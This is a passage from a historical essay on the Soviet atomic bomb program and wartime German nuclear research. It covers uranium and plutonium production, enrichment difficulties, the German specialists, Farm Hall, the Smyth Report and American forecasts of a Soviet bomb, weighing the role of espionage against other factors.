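The two periods are not directly comparable because they start at different stages of the work. The American period starts when hardly anybody had made pure uranium metal in quantity, while the Soviet period starts in June 1946, a year and a half after the first Soviet ingot. If the Soviet period is counted from November 1944, when Kurchatov set the purity requirements, it comes to 24 months. The two countries then took almost exactly the same time, though the Soviet Union had much more metal at the end.

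The Soviet count also includes a year of work with a German team. Its leader, Nikolaus Riehl, had been chief scientist at the Auer company, which made Germany's uranium during the war. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* notes that the Germans already had experience producing and casting the metal. Soviet troops stripped Riehl's factories and sent the equipment to Elektrostal. They sent one vacuum oven to Siberia by mistake and had to fly it back. When Avraamy Zavenyagin, the secret police general in charge, asked the workmen where each piece of apparatus had come from, they answered Germany every time.

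The calcium also came from Germany. Aircraft flew it out of Bitterfeld from November 1945 until September 1946, and the Soviet Union kept importing it until its own large plant opened in 1950.

Information sped up this work in at least one respect. Riehl learned of a much faster way to purify uranium from a Russian translation of the Smyth Report, and his colleagues had it running by June 1946, using equipment from a ceramics factory in Germany. A Soviet scientist suggested a second improvement, using a different uranium compound for the final step, but did not explain where he had got the idea. Riehl assumed that it came from spies, while other veterans say that a Moscow institute had tried it in 1944. The plant adopted it as its main method only in 1947, too late for most of the research reactor's fuel.

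The problem was not really solved in November 1946, when the plant found almost a hundred times the permitted amount of boron, a strong neutron absorber, in its uranium. Investigators blamed a batch of badly treated graphite from a Moscow factory, but Riehl had another explanation. He remembered that his company had kept its oxide in a shed that had once held boric acid, and that the zealous officers who collected the oxide had also swept up dirt from the floor.

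The 6-to-23 comparison is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of espionage. The Soviet Union had access to captured uranium, a factory's worth of equipment and the people who knew how to use it, as well as published and stolen reports, and the timing is not enough to separate their effects.

### The first reactor

The research reactor, F-1, needed about 400 tons of graphite to slow the neutrons. Ordinary graphite contained too many impurities, so the Moscow Electrode Plant had to change its method and replace all its equipment to make a pure enough grade. It succeeded by August 1945, over a year before the uranium was ready.

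Kurchatov started F-1 at his laboratory in Moscow on 25 December 1946, with 45 tons of uranium in more than 30,000 pieces. It was the first reactor in Europe to sustain a chain reaction, four years after Fermi's. Stalin ordered complete secrecy. Pervukhin, the deputy premier, wrote that the success gave everyone confidence that they were on the right course. The program already had detailed descriptions of working American reactors, but most of its staff had never seen them.

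The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* calls the first Soviet reactor, F-1, an almost exact copy of an American one. Kurchatov received drawings and measurements from Chicago in mid-1944 but still needed two and a half years to start F-1, largely because he had to wait for uranium and graphite, a wait that better drawings would not have shortened.

F-1 was too small to make plutonium for a bomb. It was used mainly to test materials, settle the design of a much larger production reactor and give chemists their first tiny quantities of reactor-made plutonium to practice on. Kurchatov had Nikolai Dollezhal, the director of an institute for chemical machinery, begin designing the production reactor in March 1946, nine months before F-1 started. Steel, aircraft and materials specialists from other ministries joined the work. Kurchatov knew that American reactors of this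 kind had worked, which made starting so early much less risky than it would have been with only theory to go on.

### Chelyabinsk-40

The government chose a site in the Urals for the plutonium works, close to the tank factories of Chelyabinsk and a large power station that had opened in 1942. The works consisted of three plants: a production reactor, a chemical plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel, and a metal works to turn it into bomb parts. A closed town, Chelyabinsk-40, housed the staff.

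About 45,000 people worked on the construction in 1947 and 1948, and most of them were prisoners. The secret police ran both the labor camps and much of the atomic project, so officials could move tens of thousands of men to a building site without recruiting them. At the enrichment plant near Sverdlovsk, where 7,000 prisoners worked, builders slept in wooden barracks that held about 150 men each. They had almost no machinery at first and worked by hand. Construction machines began arriving in 1947, but most came in 1948 and 1949. A prisoner who exceeded his daily quota by enough could have that day counted as three days of his sentence.

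Kurchatov and Boris Vannikov, the project's chief administrator, lived near the reactor for more than a year while crews assembled it and brought it into operation. Beria visited regularly. The later stages went as follows:

| Step | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Production reactor reaches full power | 22 June 1948 |
| Separation plant begins work | end of 1948 |
| Production reactor shuts down for major repairs | January 1949 |
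| Metal works receives its first plutonium from the separation plant | 26 February 1949 |
| Production reactor restarts | end of March 1949 |
| Metal works makes its first piece of plutonium metal, 8.7 grams | 14 April 1949 |
| Metal works completes the plutonium parts for RDS-1 | early August 1949 |
| Test of RDS-1 | 29 August 1949 |

The reactor broke down several times in its first months before the operators shut it down for repairs. It is hard to tell how much the shutdown delayed the bomb, because the chemists could keep processing uranium that had already left the reactor. After the repairs, the reactor ran for almost 40 years.

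Plutonium was difficult to separate because it made up only about one part in ten thousand of the used fuel. For each ton of uranium, the separation plant used more than 25 tons of acid and other chemicals and about 2,000 tons of cooling water. A full reactor load of 150 tons therefore required nearly 4,000 tons of chemicals. The Radium Institute in Leningrad, which had studied radioactive elements since the 1920s, worked out the method, and factories across the country supplied the equipment.

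In the final stage, the supply of plutonium held up the bomb. KB-11 had solved its last design problems before the metal works received any plutonium. The finished parts arrived in August, and the test took place within the month.

### The German specialists

About 200 German specialists came to the Soviet Union after the war, and by the end of 1948 there were roughly 300. Some came willingly under contract, though official Soviet histories say that all of them did. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate in physics, felt that he could not compete with American physicists and did not want their charity. Others had less choice. Two officers asked Riehl to join them in Berlin for a few days of talks, and he did not return to Germany for ten years. Two scientists at a laboratory in Obninsk went on strike in 1948. The authorities had just fenced in the site and had not let the men go home when their two-year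 contracts ended; Oleynikov cannot tell which of these provoked the strike. The authorities imprisoned both men and sentenced one to 25 years in labor camps.

Most of the senior Germans worked on enrichment at two institutes in former sanatoriums on the Black Sea. Manfred von Ardenne, an inventor with a private laboratory in Berlin, headed one, and Hertz headed the other. Von Ardenne recalled that Beria first told him to build an atomic bomb. Von Ardenne feared that anyone who did so would never be allowed to leave, so he proposed that his institute work on enrichment while the Russians built the bomb. Beria agreed, and no German took part in designing the weapon.

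Russian and American writers have judged the German scientists' contribution very differently. PIR Center's *Интервью с А.К. Чернышевым* (2023), an interview with the nuclear specialist A. K. Chernyshev, puts the Russian view simply, saying that intelligence supplied the physical scheme of the bomb and the Soviet Union created all of the technology and production itself. CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) concludes that the Soviet Union had too few scientists and facilities at the end of the war to run an independent atomic program properly, and needed the Germans to fill the gap.

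Chernyshev's description fits the production reactor and the separation plant well enough, but it omits Elektrostal, where Riehl was one of only two people to become a Hero of Socialist Labor, the highest civilian honor, after the 1949 test. It also omits the instruments. Soviet factories made so few electronic parts that the equipment for measuring the first explosion consisted mainly of captured German components, and the control board at the test site contained 200 relays from a V-2 missile factory.

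The rest of the German work mattered less to the first bomb. One team designed a heavy water plant that did not start until 1952, filled with foam when it did, and never ran reliably. The enrichment specialists had more success, but mostly after 1949.

### Enrichment at Sverdlovsk-44

Soviet scientists had extensive information about gaseous diffusion. They knew from the American success that the method worked, they had Fuchs's figures, and by Oleynikov's account they even had blueprints of the Oak Ridge plant. Construction began near Sverdlovsk in December 1945, at a site code-named Sverdlovsk-44, several months before work started on the plutonium plants. Yet plutonium from Chelyabinsk-40 was in a bomb by August 1949, before Sverdlovsk-44 had produced any weapons-grade uranium.

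Gaseous diffusion enriches uranium so little in each pass through the fine holes of a barrier that a plant has to repeat the step thousands of times, with each machine feeding the next. The first Soviet plant, D-1, had about 6,200 machines, which all had to run continuously. If each machine had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, an average of about six would fail every day. A leak in one machine can also spoil the gas in its neighbors.

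The barriers were the first difficulty. The project held a secret competition to design them, and a Moscow factory that made hard alloys won. Too many of the holes in its barriers were so large that everything passed through without being separated. The Soviets knew from intelligence that they needed a barrier and roughly what it had to do, but a factory still had to learn to make enormous areas of it to a uniform standard.

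When operators started the first groups of machines in 1948, practically no enriched gas came out. There were two main causes. The compressor makers had fitted the bearings too tightly to expand when they warmed, so the bearings soon failed. The gas also reacted with moisture in air that leaked in and turned into a powder that stuck to the inside of the machines. Much of the uranium therefore never reached the end.

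Beria came to inspect the plant. After listening to Kikoin and the other managers, he told them that the country had given them everything they had asked for and that they had three months. If they failed, he said, they should "prepare rusks," meaning dried bread to take to prison. He then arranged for leading chemists to advise them. The staff installed new motors, built a supply of dry air for the workshops and replaced nearly 5,000 leaking compressors, which must have been almost four fifths of the original machines.

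Accounts differ on whether the Germans helped. Shamberg describes a visit of a couple of days, after which the Germans said they were astounded by the size of the plant and had nothing to suggest. Oleynikov says that Hertz, his colleague Heinz Barwich and the chemist Peter Thiessen came in October 1948 and stayed for more than a month. By his account, Thiessen and a Soviet colleague proposed a treatment to protect the inner surfaces from corrosion. Kruglov, in *Center 813 Producing 235U*, objects that foreign writers obviously overestimate the German share in enrichment.

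Oleynikov's account is more specific, and the government later gave Thiessen a Stalin Prize of the first class, so the Germans probably did contribute something to the repairs. Barwich, Hertz and a Russian physicist named Krutkov, a former convict, had also worked on how to keep the flow of gas stable through the whole chain of machines, and they shared a prize for it in 1951. Barwich and Hertz each received 40,000 rubles, and Krutkov received 20,000.

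Kruglov's objection does have some force, though, for the barriers in the first plant. Thiessen's group and another German team developed better types, but these went into a second generation of machines. Until 1950 the fine nickel wire for Thiessen's version had to come from Germany, because Soviet industry could not make it.

Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, dates D-1's start to November 1949, three months after the first bomb test. Its product was at first only about 75 percent uranium-235, short of weapons grade, so a second plant had to enrich it further using magnets. Lev Artsimovich's group had developed this magnetic method, which was too slow and wasteful to be the main one but could further enrich small amounts of already enriched uranium. By the end of 1952, after many of its machines had been replaced and improved, D-1 was producing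 tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year.

Priority explains part of the difference between the two routes, since Kurchatov had bet on plutonium for the first bomb and spent more than a year living beside the reactor. But Sverdlovsk-44 was also a high enough priority for Beria to threaten its managers in person. The kind of manufacturing each route needed seems to have mattered more. A reactor is one large machine that operators can stop, repair and restart, as they did at Chelyabinsk-40, whereas a diffusion plant depends on thousands of precise, airtight machines of a type that Soviet factories had never made. Other industrial countries were also slow to master diffusion. According to Shamberg, Britain did so only in 1956 and France in 1967.

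The American example may also have steered the Soviets away from centrifuges, a better method in the long run, but diffusion was probably the right choice for the 1940s. Around 1940 Khariton and others favored centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning the gas. Soviet scientists gave them up in favor of diffusion when they learned what the Americans were doing. The first Soviet centrifuge weighed almost a ton and had no clear use. A German group on the Black Sea under Max Steenbeck, with Gernot Zippe in charge of experiments, took centrifuges up again in 1946. Even Steenbeck's much lighter design took a decade to reach a pilot plant, at Sverdlovsk-44 in 1957. From 1964 the Soviet Union gradually replaced its diffusion plants with centrifuges.

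### The first Soviet bomb with enriched uranium

Shamberg writes that the uranium went into the second Soviet bomb, which would be RDS-2. Oleynikov says that the third bomb tested, RDS-3, had uranium-235 parts. Oleynikov is almost certainly right, but the disagreement makes little difference to the date because both tests took place in 1951.

The confusion probably comes from the names. In June 1946 the government ordered two bombs from KB-11, a plutonium bomb called RDS-1 and a uranium bomb called RDS-2. But the RDS-2 that the Soviet Union tested in 1951 was KB-11's own improved plutonium design, which weighed half as much as the copy of the American bomb. RDS-3, which followed within weeks, contained both plutonium and uranium-235. The prizes fit this order of events, since the government rewarded the main enrichment scientists only after the 1951 tests, more than two years after the first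 plutonium bomb.

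## Knowing that the bomb works: Germany, Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

The Soviet Union built almost all of its reactors and plants after August 1945, when the whole world knew that atomic bombs worked. Its scientists also had thousands of pages from spies, so the Soviet record alone can't show how much it helped just to know that a bomb was possible. Wartime Germany is a useful comparison because it had able physicists and an early start but knew almost nothing about the Allied project, and it surrendered two months before the first atomic test.

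### What German physicists believed

When war broke out in September 1939, German Army Ordnance brought leading nuclear physicists together in the Uranium Club. Werner Heisenberg wrote the group's basic theory that December. He concluded that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium, but that a bomb would need almost pure uranium-235. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) recounts that he expected separating this isotope to take an enormous technical effort, if it was possible at all. He later called this conclusion "great luck."

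In the summer of 1940 his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker saw that an easier route was to make a new explosive element in a reactor. He had picked the wrong element, but an American article that soon reached Berlin pointed to the right one, plutonium. The Germans therefore knew of the plutonium route more than two years before Kurchatov did, yet they hardly pursued it. Army Ordnance praised the idea in the introduction to its main report of February 1942, but the technical chapters, which drew on more than 130 secret papers, described no work on it.

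By then the Army was giving up the project because it wanted only research that would produce weapons within about nine months. In June 1942 the physicists met Albert Speer, the new armaments minister. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall (6./7. August 1945)*, they told Speer that building a bomb with the resources available would take at least three to five years. Speer concluded that it would come too late for the war. Fewer than a hundred people at 22 institutes continued reactor research and basic physics. The project cost about 10 million marks in all, while the V-2 rocket cost 2 billion.

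Three to five years was a reasonable estimate. The Manhattan Project began two months after the meeting with Speer and took almost three years, in a country that had more than twice Germany's economic output and was not being bombed. The German physicists knew that a bomb was possible in principle and were roughly right about how long it would take, but they did not know that another country would decide it was worth the effort.

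The Germans also had no worked-out account of the bomb itself. Frisch and Peierls, the two refugees in Birmingham, had written one in a few days in the spring of 1940, and it gave the British government something to act on. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, consider the lack of a German equivalent the greatest obstacle to a German program. Amand Lucas explains in *Europhysics News* (2007) that Frisch and Peierls greatly underestimated the bomb's size, and that this mistake helped win it the highest priority in Britain.

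Lucas also accepts the historian Paul Lawrence Rose's view that Heisenberg had made the opposite mistake by 1940, and that his estimate of several tons of uranium-235 made the bomb a lower priority. This is doubtful, because in 1945 Hahn remembered Heisenberg giving a much lower figure, and Heisenberg said that he had never calculated the amount. The difficulty of separating any useful amount of uranium-235 was discouraging enough without such a high estimate.

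Scholars disagree about how far behind the Germans were on paper. The historian Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, grants that Heisenberg had no comprehensive understanding of bomb physics in mid-1942, but adds that nobody in Britain or America had one either. Reed (2025), reviewing the book in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, replies that three British and American reports had by then covered the bomb's size, power, triggering and practical engineering. Reed's argument is stronger, because an official could read those reports, despite their errors, and decide whether to spend money, and Speer had nothing like them.

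Proof that a bomb worked would probably not have saved the German program in 1942. Popp and colleagues judge that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's reach, since the American one took two thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and labor. They think Germany had a small chance of building a few plutonium bombs in 1944, but only if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940.

A hint about which route to take might have been worth more. Army Ordnance had ruled out graphite for its reactors and relied on heavy water from occupied Norway, a choice that Popp and de Klerk estimate cost two years. It could have corrected the mistake if it had learned that Fermi's reactor in Chicago ran on graphite. The project was also short of uranium for no good reason. About 370 tonnes of uranium oxide arrived from Belgium during the war and none of it went to the physicists. (Soviet search teams probably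 found much of it in 1945.)

German intelligence never supplied the hint that a bomb was feasible. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes a list of questions that Germany sent in early 1945 to an agent in America whose radio the FBI controlled. The first questions were about where and how the Americans made heavy water, though the reactors already running at Hanford used graphite. The list did not mention enrichment.

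### Farm Hall

In July 1945 the Allies moved ten German scientists to Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. Most of them believed they led the world in reactor research. On the evening of 6 August the British officer in charge told Otto Hahn, the chemist who had discovered fission with Fritz Strassmann, that an atomic bomb had fallen on Japan. Hahn told the others at dinner.

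The German scientists did not believe the news of Hiroshima. In the excerpts Bernstein and Cassidy edited in *Bomb Apologetics*, Heisenberg asked whether the report had mentioned uranium. Told that it had not, he suggested that some American "dilettante" had fooled the authorities. He could not imagine the Americans having tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn asked why Heisenberg had once told him that a small fraction of that would be enough. Heisenberg answered that they did not even know the order of magnitude.

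Some of the German scientists' guesses were good even before the nine o'clock news convinced them that the bomb was real. Karl Wirtz bet that the Americans had separated the uranium by diffusion, and Paul Harteck raised the possibility of an explosive made in a reactor. After the broadcast, Harteck suggested that the Americans had used mass spectrographs, laboratory instruments that sort atoms with magnets, and Heisenberg later imagined a hundred thousand of them. The Americans had used both diffusion and magnets at Oak Ridge, though their magnetic machines were far larger than laboratory instruments.

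That night Heisenberg explained the bomb to Hahn. He understood why it needed fast neutrons and uranium-235, but he got its size wrong. He imagined a neutron wandering through the uranium while fission repeatedly doubled the number of neutrons, and he took the distance it would wander as the bomb's radius. A correct calculation compares the neutrons that fission produces with those that escape through the surface, and it gives a far smaller answer. Heisenberg said his method gave about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy repeated his calculation and got 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry, so the news that an aircraft had dropped the bomb was enough to show that he was wrong.

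Heisenberg got further with the theory of the bomb in the eight days after Hiroshima than in the previous six years. On 14 August he gave his colleagues a lecture outlining a proper calculation, though Walker notes that the result was still inaccurate.

Heisenberg's calculation after Hiroshima is the best evidence for Norbert Wiener's remark that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already halfway to it, but the evidence is limited. Besides the bomb's existence, the BBC had announced the cost of the project and the power of the explosion, and newspapers added details every day. Frisch and Peierls had also needed only a few days for their calculation, without knowing that a bomb would work. Heisenberg seems to have lacked a reason to do the calculation until Hiroshima. After eight days he had a better theory but still no fissile material, like Frisch and Peierls in 1940.

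### The dispute over the recordings

The scientists also discussed why they had not built a bomb. Weizsäcker suggested that the physicists had, on principle, not wanted to succeed. The next day he said history would record that the Germans made a peaceful reactor while the Allies developed "this ghastly weapon of war." Max von Laue, the only one of the ten who had not worked on uranium or fission, later called this story the *Lesart*, or version.

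Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) traces the quarrel that followed. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the American mission that captured the group, wrote in 1947 that they had failed because they did not understand the physics. In his popular history of 1956, Robert Jungk portrayed them as conspiring to keep the bomb from Hitler, but he later admitted to wishful thinking. The Allies released the transcripts in 1992. Within six years, Thomas Powers had used them to portray Heisenberg as a resister who denied Hitler the bomb, and Rose had used them to portray him as the moral equal of the worst Nazis.

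The transcripts can support all of these because they are fragments. The British wiped and reused the discs after copying out what interested them, and apart from a few passages only an English translation survives. The speakers were upset and contradicted one another. Erich Bagge called it absurd for Weizsäcker to say that he had not wanted the project to succeed, and added that this might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them. Wellerstein notes signs that some of the men suspected there were microphones.

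More recent writers disagree mainly over what Heisenberg's confusion means. Walker thinks much of it came from a lack of information and a desperate wish not to have been outdone. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence that he did the calculation during the war, and call it absurd to suppose that he understood more and hid it even from Hahn. In *The German Uranium Project* (2000), Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, infers from Heisenberg's ignorance that he had not worked on a bomb. Gottstein (2016) gives the most sympathetic account, in which Heisenberg honestly judged a wartime bomb impracticable, did not calculate its size precisely, and was relieved to escape a moral decision.

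Popp and de Klerk go further and argue that the scientists deliberately held back, even on reactors, to avoid interesting politicians in a bomb. They point to odd omissions. In 1940 Harteck wanted all the available uranium for a promising reactor experiment but got 185 kilograms, far too little. In 1942 Heisenberg declined Speer's offer to build large cyclotrons, which the physicists needed to study plutonium.

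Low priority and rivalry between groups could also explain these omissions. The theory of deliberate restraint is harder to reconcile with the fact that some scientists volunteered ideas for weapons. Harteck wrote to the Army about nuclear explosives in April 1939, and Weizsäcker proposed a reactor-made explosive the next year. Most of the evidence fits a less dramatic account, close to Walker's, in which the physicists did not study a bomb seriously because they believed it would come too late for the war, and some were glad of the excuse.

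Whatever the German physicists' motives, Speer depended on them to say whether a bomb was practicable. Their opinion would have mattered much less if another country had already exploded one. Kurchatov was in the opposite position during the war, convinced that a bomb was practicable when the politicians were not.

### The silence of the journals

Georgi Flerov had helped to discover spontaneous fission in 1940, and he checked foreign journals to see who had responded. According to Wellerstein, nobody was citing the paper. Flerov inferred from the journals' silence that other countries were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to leading physicists, the Academy of Sciences and government officials before writing to Stalin that a nuclear weapon would revolutionize warfare and that it would be a disaster if other countries had one first.

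Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific intelligence for the secret police, noticed the same gap and asked Soviet officers abroad to find out which laboratories were working on uranium. Shamberg describes Flerov's letter as one more item on a pile of intelligence reports, and it was not decisive.

The inference was correct about Britain and America, but an outsider could learn from the lack of published fission papers only that capable people thought a bomb worth hiding, not whether they were succeeding. American physicists had agreed among themselves in 1940 to withhold papers on fission, two years before the Manhattan Project began. The German government had also stopped open publication on fission in the autumn of 1939, and Germany never came close to a bomb.

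Allied scientists read the German journals in the opposite way. Popp and colleagues count some 500 German papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays published during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls went through this literature for the British and found it reassuring. In August 1942 he wrote a survey of it with Klaus Fuchs, who was already spying for the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer was more cautious in 1944 about a German paper on uranium-238 that suggested ignorance of a decisive point, warning that the ignorance might be feigned.

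The Germans could have made Flerov's inference themselves. At Farm Hall, Hahn remarked that British and American journals had published nothing on fission since early 1940. German physicists could have noticed this as easily as Soviet ones, but they were sure they were ahead, so they had little reason to look.

### Why Moscow waited for Hiroshima

By the summer of 1945 Moscow had known about the Manhattan Project for years, and Fuchs had told it to expect a test in July. Yet the Soviet project was still tiny. In the spring of 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had about as many people as the whole German project. The Soviets had far better information than the Germans, but until August 1945 they had not built much more than the Germans had.

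Stalin signed the decree that changed this on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. According to an English translation published by the Wilson Center, it set up a Special Committee of nine under Beria. Kurchatov and Peter Kapitsa were the only physicists on it. Other members ran the Communist Party's administration, the state planning office and the munitions industry. The committee could give orders to any ministry, and nobody could ask about the new directorate under it without permission. Someone had written the most sensitive words into the typed decree by hand, which Shamberg takes as a sign that the leaders did not trust their typists. Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. Carnegie Quarterly cites a 1950 CIA estimate that as many as 460,000 people were working on the bomb.

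One explanation is that Hiroshima removed technical doubt. Beria had suspected that the spies' reports were a trap, and Stalin had thought a bomb of such power impossible. Unlike the reports, the destruction of a city could not have been faked. This explanation applies only to the politicians, because Kurchatov had accepted since 1942 that a bomb was feasible.

The other explanation is that Hiroshima changed what Stalin wanted. In Holloway's account, Stalin, Beria and Molotov had not understood how the bomb would affect international relations. After the attack, Stalin feared that the United States would use its monopoly to shape the postwar settlement, and he wanted a Soviet bomb to end that monopoly.

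The order of events is weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations. Shamberg writes that Soviet intelligence told Stalin about the American test of 16 July, but that the use of the bomb on cities affected him much more. If technical doubt had been the only obstacle, news of the test should have been enough. But only three weeks passed between the test and Hiroshima, and Marshal Georgy Zhukov later recalled Stalin saying during those weeks that Kurchatov must speed up.

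The end of the war also mattered because it freed workers and factories, but it cannot be the whole reason. Germany surrendered in early May 1945, and Kurchatov and Beria's request for more staff that month was still modest.

The American decision is a more useful comparison. The MAUD Committee's findings reached both Washington and Moscow in the autumn of 1941. Roosevelt gave initial approval that October without proof that a bomb would work. Walker finds it hard to imagine the Americans spending so much without the fear of a German bomb. The Soviet government did nothing for almost a year. With German troops near Moscow and hardly any uranium, Stalin faced a much harder choice than Roosevelt, but the two had much the same evidence about the physics.

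A change in political will therefore explains more of what happened in August 1945 than the removal of doubt does. A government that is frightened enough will build a bomb without proof that it will work, as the Americans did. Proof still helped, because after Hiroshima nobody around Stalin could argue that the project was a hoax or a waste. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had kept him fully informed before they used theirs.

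### The Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, five days after Hiroshima, the US government released a detailed account of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. General Groves had approved it, even though he was in charge of keeping the project secret.

Officials published the Smyth Report partly because they believed that citizens of a democracy should know about such a weapon, and because they assumed that the Soviet Union could easily find out most of what Smyth wrote. Tens of thousands of former employees could now talk and journalists were looking for stories, so Groves also wanted one document that people could discuss freely while everything outside it stayed secret.

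Smyth explained the physics of fission, the scale of the effort and the main ways of making fissile material. He left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. He mentioned the gun method of setting off a bomb but not implosion, which had worked in the New Mexico test and at Nagasaki.

The Soviet government soon had a Russian translation of the Smyth Report. In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, the historian Michael Gordin describes the report as a general guide to enrichment and a checklist of the problems to solve. It also served as a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers the government was drafting into the project. The future novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn came across a copy in a labor camp.

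Kurchatov could give the translation to anyone, which he could not do with the spies' papers. This made it especially valuable to people such as Riehl at Elektrostal, who were outside the small circle that knew about the spies.

Groves's censorship was not perfect. Soon after the first Hanford reactor started, it shut down for a time because a by-product of fission was absorbing neutrons. Smyth's original text mentioned this problem in one sentence, which Groves had considered a borderline secret. Someone cut the sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published. Wellerstein found that the Russian translators claimed to follow the Princeton edition but printed the missing sentence word for word. They must also have had the earlier version, and anyone who compared the two could see what the Americans regretted saying. Whether this helped the Soviet reactor builders is unknown.

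Officials in Washington argued for years about the release of the Smyth Report. Groves cared most about protecting advanced technical details and thought that Smyth had done so. His critics answered that a general outline saves a follower time, because it shows which lines of work are worth pursuing. Even omissions could help, since a method that Smyth left out had probably failed. Gordin concludes that in the late 1940s the critics were "more right than wrong."

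That seems fair, although neither side yet knew that spies had already given Moscow much of what Groves was trying to protect, including implosion. The outline was more useful to a government whose spies had supplied the missing parts, but it still did not spare Soviet engineers years of trouble with diffusion barriers and leaking compressors.

### "The only secret"

People often say that the only real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and that the United States gave this away at Hiroshima. The claim has many versions, often unattributed. Wiener published a clear one in the early 1950s, writing that the fact that the bomb could be built was the one secret that might have been kept, and that the Americans had given it to every potential enemy.

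Wiener's point was about which secrets a government can keep. He expected other countries to repeat the work soon anyway, so he saw little sense in trying to hide the rest. The popular version makes a much stronger claim about what a follower needs to know.

President Truman had said nearly the opposite in October 1945. He told reporters that the science behind the bomb was already known around the world and that only the practical know-how was an American secret. He was explaining why he would not share that know-how, whereas Wiener was arguing that hiding it would not work.

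The saying is largely right about the decision to build. The Soviet Union had the MAUD report, drawings of the Chicago reactor and Fuchs's figures, but it still did not commit itself until after Hiroshima. No spy could have delivered proof before 16 July 1945, because the Americans had none until the Trinity test that day.

Once a country had decided to build a bomb, knowing that the bomb worked was not enough to guide its design. A country with only the news of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and a copy of the Smyth Report would have known that plutonium bombs work, but the gun would have been the only method it had read about for setting one off. Its designers could easily have spent a year or more on the plutonium gun that had failed at Los Alamos. Soviet designers avoided this because of Fuchs's warning.

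## How much time the Soviet program saved

Fuchs's warning about the plutonium gun may have spared Soviet designers a year or more of wasted work. It did not necessarily bring the test forward by that much, because they also had to wait for plutonium. No one can know when the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without its spies, but many people have guessed. Before the first Soviet test in August 1949, Americans forecast when it would happen, mostly without allowing for espionage. Since then, officials, historians and veterans have estimated how much the spies contributed.

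### Forecasts before the test

The Interim Committee, which advised the American government on atomic policy, concluded on 31 May 1945 that the bomb's secrets would not last. The next day it heard from executives of four companies that had built, equipped or run the wartime plants: DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, this meeting further convinced the committee that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in production facilities. That meant the Soviet Union would have comparable plants between 1948 and 1955. The executives were estimating how long it takes to build factories, a subject they knew. Their estimate proved correct, but the range was so wide that this was likely.

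General Groves expected the Soviet Union to take much longer. According to a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, he estimated twenty years at about the time of these meetings. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports two estimates he gave that autumn. In September Groves told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need three years to develop the science, with German help, and five years of major effort to solve the industrial problems. In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power with "no particular ideas" would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how much secrecy it gave up.

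In late November Groves explained his reasoning to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945). He said that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, while one working openly would need five to seven with a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland, which he named for its precision machinery. By help he meant exact designs, specifications and metallurgical processes. The chairman, Brien McMahon, thought so much help would make the job far quicker. Groves replied that it could only if the Americans also sent workers.

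Groves told the senators that the real secret was how to prepare the material rather than the work at Los Alamos. DuPont had used more than 10,000 subcontractors at Hanford. Groves estimated that at least half of them had needed special know-how, some of which had taken American industry more than 18 months to learn.

Groves thought that foreign designs and machinery could save a follower eight years or more. He apparently did not consider that the Soviets might be getting the designs from spies and the machinery from occupied Germany. Gordin finds this striking, because Groves knew more than anyone else about Soviet spying on the project. But espionage cannot explain his whole mistake. Even for a country with every kind of help, he forecast a bomb no earlier than late 1950, more than a year after the actual Soviet test. He had also underestimated Soviet effort. Three months after Stalin's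 decree, he told senators that as far as he knew no other country had really started.

McMahon got Groves to agree that his figures were a guess. Groves added that the true figure might be 40 to 50 years, because people who knew some of these countries doubted that anyone there would dare to make the necessary mistakes.

Most physicists who spoke publicly expected a shorter wait. Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American program, told Congress in October 1945 that it might take six years. In a 1946 essay, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe compared the motives, scientists, technology, starting points and uranium access of countries from the Soviet Union to Argentina, and estimated five years, or about 1951. Time's *World War III Preview* summarized their conclusion as being that almost any industrial nation could do this without stealing anything. Time also reported that Irving Langmuir,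 a Nobel laureate at General Electric who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, thought the Russians had excellent scientists and might need only three years, which turned out to be right.

Physicists who had held senior posts in the project were less alarmed. In 1948 Arthur Compton, who had directed its Chicago laboratory, said that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that he would not be surprised if they took until 1970. Oppenheimer wrote the same year that they would not have a bomb "for a long time to come." In 1954 he admitted this had been a bad guess.

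In September 1948 the CIA told the Secretary of Defense that the first Soviet test might come as early as mid-1950 but would probably come in mid-1953. Gordin points out that mid-1950 was five years after the American explosions of 1945, and mid-1953 was about five years after the memorandum. People had been saying "five years" since the war, and by 1948 they were counting from the date of the estimate.

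| Forecaster | Made | Soviet bomb expected | What the forecaster assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim Committee | June 1945 | 1948–1955 (plants) | The Soviets must build plants like the American ones |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–1965 | Secret work, no foreign help |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1950–1952 | Open work with foreign designs and machinery |
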